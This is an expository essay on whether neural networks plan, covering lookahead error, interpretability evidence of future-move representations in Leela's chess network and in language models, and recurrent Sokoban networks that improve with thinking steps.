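### Errors that accumulate in a model

The programs in these game studies compute exactly which position each move leads to, so they can be wrong only in estimating its value. A system that has learned its model can also predict the wrong position. If each predicted step is right 98% of the time, and one mistake makes every later step wrong, a ten-step prediction is right 82% of the time and a fifty-step prediction only 36%.

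Looking a few steps ahead can still be worthwhile. Suppose a system's first judgement of an option is off by 10 points. Suppose also that each step of lookahead halves this error, because the system gets closer to the final result, but adds 1 point of error from the model. After *n* steps, the total error is 10/2ⁿ + *n* points.

| Steps ahead | Error of judgement | Error from the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
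| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 3 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 4 | 4.625 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 10 | 10.01 |

Looking ahead three steps works best, and looking ahead ten works no better than not looking ahead at all. With a more accurate model, the best depth would be greater. Differences in model accuracy may therefore explain why published results conflict. Hamrick and colleagues note that long simulated sequences hurt performance in some settings because model errors compound, while in others performance keeps rising with search depth.

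Considering more options can lead to a worse decision when the planner's predictions are inaccurate. Suppose a driver's map still shows a bridge that closed last year. With one minute to plan, the driver takes the familiar main road, but with ten minutes, the driver compares more routes, chooses a shortcut across the bridge, and arrives late. A planner that compares many options tends to pick one whose predicted outcome is too favourable, and a longer search finds more such options.

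### Planners that finish

Other planners stop improving because they have found the best answer. In the errands example, a program that has a correct map and has compared all 120 routes can't improve on the shortest one, however long it runs.

The 8-puzzle is small enough to solve from every solvable position. In *Search Pathology of 8 Puzzle*, Piltaver (2007) worked backward from the finished puzzle, to a depth of 31 moves, and recorded the fewest moves needed from each one. A program could then use this record to choose its moves, much like Shannon's dictionary of chess positions. The lookahead took place when Piltaver's program built the record, as background planning.

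A program of this sort, while it is still calculating, fits the "one-shot improvement" profile in Dean and Boddy's classification. A procedure with this profile gives nothing of value until some time τ, then delivers its full result and never improves on it. If the system needs an answer sooner, it falls back on a default action. A route planner that prints nothing until it has found the shortest route is an example. The decision improves only once, when the exact answer replaces the default.

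This satisfies the formal version of the criterion, because *q*(*b*) rises at τ, but it does not match Garfinkel's description of a chess player who arrives at better and better decisions. If the planner always runs until it finishes, no one can vary its budget, so a researcher would have to read its instructions, as with the sealed Go machine.

### Some budgets, on some tasks

Garfinkel's criterion still holds in these cases because its formal version requires improvement only over some range of budgets, at some task. A system whose performance profile rises, levels off and later falls can still meet it. This includes language models that do worse when they reason for too long, provided that shorter reasoning helped and did so by simulating outcomes.

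The range has to consist of budgets that the system could really use. Nau pointed out that a search that reaches the end of the game guarantees the best decision, so his games are no exception if a program can search them completely. A 16-turn version of his two-move game has only 65,536 final positions, which a computer can check very quickly. But by the same argument, any chess program would play perfectly after searching about 10¹²⁰ lines, and we learn nothing from that about what the program can do.

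Whether lookahead helps also depends on the task. Almost any program with adjustable lookahead will do better with more of it on chess problems that ask for checkmate in two or three moves, because the search can reach the mate and doesn't need to evaluate unfinished positions. Such problems are good for testing whether a program can plan at all, but success on them is little evidence that its lookahead helps in an ordinary middlegame, where it has to judge positions that are far from settled. To be useful, a result should therefore include the task and the search budgets, for example that a program plans at three-move mates when it can search between 100 and 10,000 positions.

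Even with these limits, the strict sense requires some success. A program whose model is wrong about everything might search for hours and never choose better than it would have without searching. It would fail Garfinkel's criterion on every task, but it would still be planning in Carlsmith's sense, just as the driver with the old map planned the trip across the closed bridge.

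## Can a fixed policy look ahead in a single pass?

A feedforward network without search cannot plan in Garfinkel's strict sense, but it might plan in the loose sense. To do so, it would have to represent the outcomes of its possible actions within a single pass and use them to choose. In 2021, Garfinkel and Kokotajlo could only guess whether any network did this. Researchers have since looked inside networks that play chess and write text.

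### The argument from depth

Garfinkel argued that planning tends to take many steps in sequence, each using the result of the one before. In a feedforward network, a layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so the number of layers limits how many steps the network can take in sequence. He wrote that eight layers did not seem nearly enough for a meaningful amount of planning. Someone replying to him agreed, and said that people often think for seconds or minutes at roughly 100 sequential steps per second. At that rate, half a minute of thought takes about 3,000 steps.

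The published AlphaGo networks had more than eight layers. The policy network of the original AlphaGo, which DeepMind described in 2016, had 13. The AlphaGo Zero network that reached a rating of 3,055 without search had 79 in its main body, plus a few more to produce the move probabilities and the value. Both numbers are far below 3,000, so the argument still holds.

A more serious problem is that lookahead needs far fewer sequential steps than calculations. In the earlier example, White considered three moves, three replies to each move and three answers to each reply, which took 27 piece counts. None of these counts depends on another, so a machine with enough parts could do them all at once. Only seven steps must happen in sequence: make a move, a reply and an answer, count the pieces, then take a maximum, a minimum and another maximum.

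Monte Carlo tree search is much harder to compress like this, because the result of each simulation helps determine where the next one goes. A network with few layers is therefore unlikely to contain a copy of AlphaGo's search, but it could still look a short way ahead along several lines in parallel. The main difficulty would then be the number of possible lines, most of which the network would have to ignore from the start.

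Kokotajlo expected lookahead to appear inside networks as developers made them larger and trained them longer, because he thought the simplest circuit that scores highly in training would do something like simulating moves. His argument assumes that training favours simple circuits, and that a circuit for simulating moves is simpler than a collection of rules of thumb with the same score. The second assumption is somewhat plausible in chess, where the rules take far less space to write down than the useful patterns. But rules of thumb might be enough to score well, since that doesn't require perfect play. Garfinkel said he would probably disagree. He wasn't sure that networks would tend to start planning as they gained layers, though he hadn't thought about it enough to take a strong view.

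### A perfect copy and a lookup table

Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a deep network that has learned to imitate a planner's decisions almost perfectly. A feedforward network of this kind would fail one of their behavioural tests, because it can't make use of extra thinking time.

A giant lookup table, like Shannon's dictionary of 10⁴³ positions, could give the same moves as the copy. Most people would say the table doesn't plan when somebody looks up a move, even if its makers planned when they filled it in. To exclude the table, the loose sense must require the simulations to happen while the system is choosing. Otherwise the table would count as a planner, because its moves depend on simulations its makers once ran.

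We can't tell from the copy's moves how it produces them. Its layers might follow a few lines of play, which would be planning in the loose sense, or they might match the position to stored patterns and the moves that usually suit them. A real network has far fewer weights than there are positions, so it can't be the full table and has to compute moves for positions it wasn't trained on. But it could do this without looking ahead. For example, it could learn that a knight attacking two rooks is usually well placed, without representing the capture that follows.

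### Chess without search

A network close to the imagined copy now exists. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million online chess games and had the program Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. This would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict the 15 billion evaluations. A transformer is a network that splits its input into items, such as words or squares, and lets each item draw information from the others. Their largest transformer had 270 million weights in 16 layers.

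In fast games against people, this network earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.3% of their starting positions were in its training data. The team compared it with programs that search, and with the networks of two of those programs playing without search. One of these two programs was Leela Chess Zero, which is open-source and built on the same principles as AlphaZero.

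| Program | Search for each move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | None | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's policy network | None | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's policy network | None | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

To choose a move, however, the program runs the transformer once for each legal move, typically about 30 times, and plays the move with the best predicted result. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a small network that outputs a move in one pass. It solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for a network of the same size that scored each move. Much of the difference came from the amount of training data, since each position supplies only one best move but about 30 scores. With equal data, the single-pass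 network was still about 250 Elo points weaker. The researchers attributed this largely to its having seen only the best moves.

A third version used the rules of chess to produce the position after each legal move and had the network score that position. With equal data, this one-step lookahead played about as well as the version that scored the moves directly. This suggests that a network can learn to judge a move about as well as if it had been shown the result, at least for a single step.

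The program's network received only the current position, so it couldn't foresee a draw by repetition. It also played indecisively when it was winning, because the training data gave every forced checkmate a score of 100%, whether it took three moves or five. In one game, a smaller network with 9 million weights passed over the quicker mate, and nothing guaranteed that it would continue with the slower one on its next move. The team worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them were clearly winning. The program therefore earned its grandmaster rating with some help from search in games it had almost won.

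Against other programs online, its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggested that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. A chess master who studied the games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely.

The team also tested the effect of depth by training small networks with different numbers of layers but the same total number of weights, so the deeper networks were narrower.

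| Layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

A network with eight layers, which Garfinkel thought too few for planning, did almost as well as one with 16. The low score with four layers suggests that training these networks is somewhat erratic. Depth clearly helps up to a point, as we would expect if the layers carry out successive steps of lookahead. But recognising complicated patterns also takes several layers, so the result doesn't show what the layers are doing.

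An impressive move doesn't show whether a network looked ahead to find it. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which describes newer networks for Leela, includes a position where only one move saves the draw. The network picks that move and correctly evaluates the position as a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. It could have done this by looking far ahead or by having learned what fortresses look like.

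### Future moves inside Leela's network

To find out which, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using Leela's policy network without its search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it has a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. Its developers had trained it to match the results of tree searches by an earlier version, so it is another real example of a copied planner.

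To find positions where rules of thumb would probably fail, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a smaller, weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a Black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, its internal numbers for the square h4 should affect that choice before the knight or the rook has moved.

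They tested this by giving the network two versions of each position, the original and one with a small change that affected the strong network's choice much more than the weak one's. They then reran the original, but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If this made the network less likely to pick the right move, the original numbers must have carried information it was using.

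They measured the effect in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, replacing the numbers for the square of White's next move, such as h4, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Replacing those for the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% to about 37%. This comparison left out the square White moves to first and the one the researchers had altered.

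They also found one way this information reaches the current decision. Transformers move information between parts of their input through components called attention heads, and one head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of White's next move to the square of the current one. Blocking this single connection lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

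Other heads connect squares that a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook, could move between. The researchers blocked the ones that would show what White's piece could do after its next move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

Finally, they trained a small program, called a probe, to read White's next move from the network's internal numbers. It identified the destination square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The probe alone would be weak evidence, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Together with the interventions, it is good evidence that the network represents a future move and relies on it.

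The researchers selected puzzles that need lookahead, so these results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. The square of Black's reply had little influence of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggested that the reply was usually obvious, or that hiding Black's best reply doesn't make White's move look any worse. Either could be true, but in minimax the value of White's move depends on Black's best reply. The experiments followed only one line of play, so they could not show whether the network compares several lines.

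A follow-up paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), examined whether the network considers longer lines and compares alternatives. It found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the traces of the seventh were faint. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, to which the network gave roughly equal probability. Disrupting the information about a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as we would expect if it were weighing the two lines against each other.

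One head was most important when the line ended in checkmate, and another when it did not. The mechanism also depended on whether successive moves went to the same square. A general search procedure would not need these distinctions. Cruz concluded that he could not tell whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

### Finding the right move and not playing it

The network sometimes finds the right move but plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move it would choose at each layer if the later layers added nothing. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. In 63% of these "forgotten puzzles", the right move was still ahead until the last operation of the last layer.

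Lookahead seemed to work normally in these positions. When the researchers repeated the earlier tests, the future moves were present and still affected the probability of the right move. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose quiet moves instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned a general preference for safety, which is sensible in most games. When they adjusted its internal activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles.

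*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler failure in a newer Leela network. White could give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 29% and a different capture 36%. The paper traces the mistake to defensive considerations involving a pawn on g2, which had too much influence and pushed the network towards a more cautious move. Lin, Jin and colleagues also found that the network processes candidate moves largely in parallel, which fits the idea that a few layers can cover several lines at once.

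Forgotten puzzles show why Carlsmith required the output to depend on simulations "in the right way". The network represents the winning line, which raises the probability of the winning move, but a preference for safety determines what it plays. The network has some capacity to plan in the loose sense, but it would be misleading to call its move in such a puzzle planned.

### Planning a later word

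A similar question arises for language models, which produce probabilities for only the next token in each forward pass. When a model's text seems to build toward a later word, the model may have represented that word in advance, or each word may simply have made the next one likely.

In 2025, Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line was about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began, though they had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers can associate with a word or idea. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful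 habit" instead.

Such planning can look just one word ahead. In the LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers described how Claude answers a question about what to call someone who studies the stars. To begin with "An" instead of "A", it must already have selected "astronomer".

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the rhyme experiment into a general test. They say that a model is planning if one of its features meets two conditions:

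- The feature represents a token that the model will write later.
- Suppressing the feature early changes the next token and at least one of the tokens in between, and the later token no longer appears.

If suppressing the feature has an effect only just before the later token, they call this improvisation. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, improvised its rhyme. Given the same line about the carrot, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" had no effect until the last word.

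They also tested the model on 60 short programming tasks that it could solve. It planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the test was inconclusive on the other 36. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. In Python, which counts from zero, the second item has the number 1. A feature for "1" was already active when the model was about to write a comma, well before it wrote the number. When they suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never specified which item to sort by.

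Having a plan did not guarantee a right answer. An earlier version of the model, without training to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for part of the correct formula and for part of a wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the features for the wrong formula, the model wrote the correct one.

Passing the test may be weak evidence of lookahead. In the sorting task, Nainani and colleagues traced the plan for "1" back to the model's first layer at the word "sorted". A single layer is very unlikely to have computed how the program should continue. It may just have learned that sorting instructions often go with this number. That association could influence several later tokens, so the model could pass the test without representing what its next token would lead to.

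### Working back from the goal

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) also thought that researchers had used the word "planning" too freely. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably read future numbers from its internal activity, even though the task needs no planning. They therefore said a model plans only if its representation of a later word causes it to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context in which the word fits (backward planning).

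Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If removing this representation stops it from writing "Austin" later, it meets the first condition. It probably doesn't meet the second, because it would have written "is" next without knowing the capital.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights. One task was to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time and had features for the upcoming noun. Removing these features made it worse at choosing "an". In the models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, the same features were often too weak, and making them five times as strong corrected many mistakes.

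A simple association between "accountant" and "an" might explain this. To test that possibility, the researchers let the noun's features affect the output directly but held all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so the noun's features seem to act partly through intermediate features that promote the right article.

The models planned much less when they wrote couplets. The largest produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the features for the first line's rhyme with those from another couplet, the second line took the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. This is forward planning, but the words leading up to the rhyme did not suit the new rhyme any better than the original words had. Most of the time, the model seemed to write the line largely independently of its ending and retrieve the rhyming sound as the end approached.

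Larger models did sometimes build up to a word over a short distance. When the researchers strengthened a feature for a particular word in the middle of a story, the models could build a suitable phrase around that word, such as "in the night". Larger models did this more often, which supports Kokotajlo's expectation about size, though only over a few words and in one family of models. It does not support his explanation that simulation would be the simplest way to score well. Hanna and Ameisen think that backward planning is hard to learn, and that models may learn it only after running out of simpler ways to improve.

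The conditions in these studies are different enough that a system could plan by one and not by another.

| Study | What the network must represent | What the representation must affect |
|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | The player's next move after the current one | The probability of the current move |
| Nainani and colleagues | A later token | The next token, a token in between, and the later token itself |
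| Hanna and Ameisen | A later word or idea | The later word, and the words that make it fit |

Jenner and colleagues did not define planning, but their evidence comes closest to showing it in Carlsmith's loose sense. A future move in chess is a consequence of the current one, and the network's choice of current move depends on it. Cruz also found evidence that the network weighs alternative lines, so it seems to plan in the loose sense in some positions. The network has 15 layers, far fewer than the "really huge number" Garfinkel expected such a network to need.

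The case for lookahead in a single pass is weaker for language models. None of the tests requires a model to represent what would follow from several possible words and choose between them. A model can select "rabbit" in advance and write towards it without comparing different ways of getting there. Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming is a very small plan, though the choice does depend on a later word.

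### Layers and thinking time

Leela's internal lookahead does not give it more time to think about a move, but Leela does improve from layer to layer. Sandmann and colleagues had the policies from different layers play against each other, with each policy always choosing the move it gave the highest probability.

| Layers used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 609 |
| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1,082 |
| 13 | 1,356 |
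| 14 | 1,670 |
| 15 | 2,268 |

This looks like a performance profile, with layers in place of simulations. The sealed Go machine counted as a planner because it reaches its move through a series of improving provisional choices, and Leela's network appears to do the same. But the Go machine repeats one procedure, which would work equally well for a 1,001st simulation. Each layer of Leela's network has its own weights, and they don't specify what a sixteenth layer should do. The developers would have to train that layer to add it, which would be further learning and would produce a different network.

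The researchers could stop the network early only by cancelling the output of its remaining layers. This removes parts of the program, whereas a search with a smaller budget runs the same program for fewer steps. The ratings also don't show that the improvement comes from lookahead. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured greedy captures, a middle layer favoured a check, and the final output was the right sacrifice. Better rules of thumb could explain much of such a change.

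A setting can make a fixed network play better without giving it more time to think. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) links higher skill settings to greater use of the deeper attention layers. But a transformer runs through all its layers in every pass, so raising the skill setting adds no steps.

The same limit applies to each token a language model writes. Having "rabbit" ready at the start of a line may improve the line, but the model can't use more layers to choose the next word. It can run more passes by writing more text before it answers, but then its own output becomes part of the input.

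Leela can use more time on a move only if its users add search. In the comparison by Ruoss and colleagues, searching with 400 simulations raises its rating from 2,292 to 2,858. Sandmann and colleagues found that the full program also recovers the right move in the forgotten puzzles if it runs enough simulations.

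## Recurrent networks that improve with thinking steps

In 2021, Garfinkel thought that recurrent networks might be able to plan because they can run for extra steps. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he called it an open and important question whether simple networks naturally develop powerful planning abilities when they are big enough and trained long enough.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the puzzle game Sokoban without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. After training, the network solved more puzzles when they gave it extra computation steps before its first move. Other researchers have since examined networks of the same design to see what they compute during those steps.

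### A puzzle with permanent mistakes

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The levels in these experiments are 10-by-10 grids with four boxes, four targets and walls around the edge. The player moves one square at a time and can't pull boxes. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the square beyond is free.

This makes some mistakes permanent. To push a box to the right, the player has to stand on its left. A box in the top-left corner has walls on its left and above it, so the player can never push it right or down. Unless that corner is a target, the player can no longer finish the level. A box against a wall can slide along the wall but never leave it. Other mistakes are harder to see in advance, such as putting one box on its target where it blocks the only route for another.

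Sokoban is also a clean test of whether thinking time helps. The player sees the whole level from the start, and nothing moves until the player does, so waiting brings no new information. If a network does better after waiting, the improvement must come from the extra computation.

A program generated the levels at random, 900,000 for training and others for testing. Guez and colleagues also made a medium-difficulty set by testing a small version of their network, with its memory erased before every move, and keeping the levels it failed to solve in ten attempts. Memory and thinking time may therefore help more on these levels than on an ordinary sample.

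### A memory for every square

The network's memory is laid out like the puzzle, with a set of numbers for each square in each of three layers. To update a square, a layer combines the picture of the level, the output of the layer before it, and its own earlier numbers for that square and the squares around it. Each layer is a convolutional LSTM, which uses the same weights at every square. Each layer also gets a summary of the whole grid, so that information can cross the grid quickly.

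Let *s* be the contents of the memory, *i* the encoded picture of the level, and *f* one run through the three layers. Before each move, the network computes

*s* ← *f*(*s*, *i*)

three times with the same weights, then chooses a move based on the result. The memory carries over to the next move.

In a thinking step, the network receives the same picture again, and the researchers ignore the move it chooses. Without thinking steps, the network runs its three layers three times before its first move, which makes nine layers of computation in sequence. Six thinking steps raise this to 7 × 9 = 63 layers, with the same 1.3 million weights.

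Training was model-free. The network received a reward for each box it pushed onto a target, a larger reward for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every move. The design did not specify what the repeated runs should compute.

### Three behavioural marks

Guez and colleagues tested the network for their three marks of planning: generalisation, learning from little data, and good use of extra thinking time.

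For the first mark, they tested the network on levels it had not trained on and compared it with other designs.

| Network | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, with a memory for every square | 80% | 99% |
| Large feedforward network | 14% | 96% |
| Recurrent, with a memory not laid out as a grid | 5% | 74% |
| Earlier network built to simulate sequences of moves | 21% | 84% |

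The recurrent network also handled more boxes than it had trained on. With seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a smaller version that had one layer and ran once per move.

When trained on only 10,000 levels, the larger version did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, and the smaller version did 33.5 points worse.

These two marks are fairly weak evidence of planning in Garfinkel's sense. The feedforward network solved 96% of new levels, so a network can generalise well in Sokoban without being able to use more time. Good rules of thumb would also work on new levels, and a network might learn them quickly.

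The third mark, improving with extra thinking steps, is close to Garfinkel's criterion. Guez and colleagues gave trained networks up to ten extra steps at the start of each level. Five networks improved by about 5% on the same 5,000 medium levels. A simpler recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve, so recurrence alone was not enough to produce the gain.

### What the extra steps change

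In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own version for 2 billion steps. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, but the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 thinking steps.

The extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels that the network solved only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early when it acted without them. In one level, it first pushed box C one square to the right, then blocked the way for box B while trying to push box A to its target, which made the level impossible. After six thinking steps, it pushed A into place first, then B, then C.

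Thinking steps did not always help. In another level, they led the network to a slower solution with unnecessary backtracking. The number of steps a level needed was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve it, so the network probably doesn't work through positions the way A* does.

The benefit of extra thinking steps appeared early in training, mostly within the first 70 million training steps. It grew a little until about 200 million, then stayed level on hard puzzles and slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculated that the network was learning to judge better when to take more time on medium puzzles, so the thinking steps the researchers added would help less.

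### Pacing before a push

The network sometimes gains time on its own by walking the player in a loop, back to the same square, without touching a box. Each move loses 0.1 points, so a loop of four moves loses 0.4. Finishing a level earns 10 points. Leaving aside the smaller rewards and the extra penalties of an unsolved level, the loop makes up for the lost points if it raises the chance of finishing by four percentage points.

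Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium levels and found that most began within the first five moves. The loops could be accidents, so the team ran three tests to see whether they serve as thinking time.

- They gave the network six thinking steps at the start. About 75% of the early loops disappeared.
- They waited until the network was about to begin a loop and replaced it with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the network then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps, which is as long as a typical solution.
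- They trained new networks that could also stand still, at a lower cost than moving. The cheaper standing still was, the more often the networks did it, while the total time spent on loops and standing still remained about the same.

These tests are good evidence that most of the loops give the network time to compute. They do not show that the network represents what it is doing, and a probe trained to detect loops from the network's internal numbers did poorly.

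The 4.7% gain probably understates how much the network's play depends on extra computation, because the network already takes some extra time by pacing, even when it isn't given more.

### Reading and changing the plan

Improvement with thinking steps doesn't establish that a network looks ahead, because extra computation can improve answers without lookahead, as it does with voting and filler tokens. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines planning by what happens inside the network. Under this definition, a network plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This is close to Carlsmith's loose sense of planning, but it explicitly requires evaluation.

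They trained probes to read from the network's memory the direction in which the player would next step onto each square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe used only the 32 numbers for that square in one layer, but it did far better than a probe given the same part of the puzzle itself, so the network had already computed much of the answer.

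The predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues gave the network five thinking steps, the routes matched its later moves more and more closely over the 15 extra runs. In some levels, an obvious route appeared first and a longer one replaced it when the first turned out to be blocked. In others, a box's route switched to a different target.

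To test whether the network relied on these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels where a short route and a long route achieved the same thing. The network normally took the short route. During play, they added the pattern for "never" to the network's memory at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random patterns of similar strength.

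| Layer changed | Player's route: probe's pattern | Player's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe's pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network therefore uses these representations to choose its moves. But the levels were simple and handmade, with 25 of each type plus rotated and mirrored copies. The random patterns also worked surprisingly often in the first two layers.

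Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the network pushed it in the new direction 49% of the time. Many of the failed changes would have ruined the level, for example by pushing a box against the wrong wall. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without ruining the level. When they steered the network towards a poor plan and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

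When the network began pacing in a loop, the same probe's predictions scored 51% on a measure of accuracy that penalizes both missed and false moves, compared with 68% at similar times in other levels. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during the loop, versus 0.60 outside loops. The network tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it paces.

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of their network after every million training steps for the first 50 million steps. Copies whose plans the probes could decode more accurately also tended to gain more from five thinking steps. We would expect this correlation if the network used those thinking steps to plan, but many things about a network improve early in training, so both could have risen without one causing the other.

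In a feedforward network trained on the same puzzles, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe could read future box moves about as well as in the recurrent network. The probe's predictions improved from the feedforward network's early layers to its middle layers, but not from one move to the next, because the network has no memory. The feedforward network may well plan in the loose sense, but not in the strict one.

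### How the plan grows

Probes show what a network represents but not how it computes this. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of this computation through the network's weights. They could also read the plan without a probe. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. For example, in a channel for pushing boxes to the right, a high number on a square means that a box there will move right.

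To check that these channels carry the plan from one step to the next, the researchers erased what each had stored at the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current picture. Erasing the 59 plan channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

The network builds its plan from both ends. One set of weights marks a few squares next to boxes and targets. Other weights extend each mark to the next square in the same direction, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. A weaker set of weights lets a path turn a corner, so paths tend to run straight until something stops them.

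A path can be completed in fewer rounds if it grows from both ends. For example, in a corridor of five squares with the box on square 1 and the target on square 5, the plan needs a "push right" mark on squares 1 to 4. In a simplified version where each end grows by one square per round, the first round marks squares 1 and 4, and the second completes the path by marking 2 and 3. Growing from the box alone would take four rounds. The real network extends paths by a few squares per run, so longer routes need more runs. This may be why thinking steps help most on levels with long solutions.

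Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers in the plan channels. If a path from the box runs into a wall, the weights that normally extend a path backwards from a target instead carry the negative number back along it. This erases the path's last few steps, so another direction can replace them. It serves the same purpose as backtracking in an ordinary search program, which returns to an earlier position when a line fails.

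If two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square until only the strongest is left. In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible at first, but only one remained within a couple of steps. Removing the weights behind this suppression kept both routes active. Suppression affects only the channels for moves that are about to happen. Separate long-term channels hold later moves, so the network can plan to push one box right across a square and another box down across it afterwards.

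Taufeeque and colleagues found the main parts of this mechanism in four other networks that they trained separately. The mechanism also contains something like a model of the game, which the network learned from reward alone. The weights that extend a "push right" mark to the next square on the right encode where the box would be after that push.

### What a sceptic can still deny

The Sokoban network improves its decisions with fixed weights and no new observations, as Garfinkel's strict sense of planning requires. Taufeeque's team reports the same 4.7% gain for six thinking steps in one paper and for ten in another, so the best number of steps is uncertain, but Guez and colleagues found a similar gain in other networks of this design.

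The improvement also has to come from simulating outcomes, and the evidence for this is strong but indirect. During thinking steps the plan gets longer and more accurate, and changing the plan changes the moves. A more direct test would be to erase the plan channels after each thinking step. If the gain disappeared while other computation continued, it would have come from the plan.

A sceptic could object that the network doesn't compare complete alternatives. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They looked for separate values for different plans and found none, though they had low confidence in this result. The later work found that the numbers in the plan channels act partly like values, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them, but a longer route doesn't lower them.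 The network usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet first, and the researchers were able to use this to make it take the longer of two routes.

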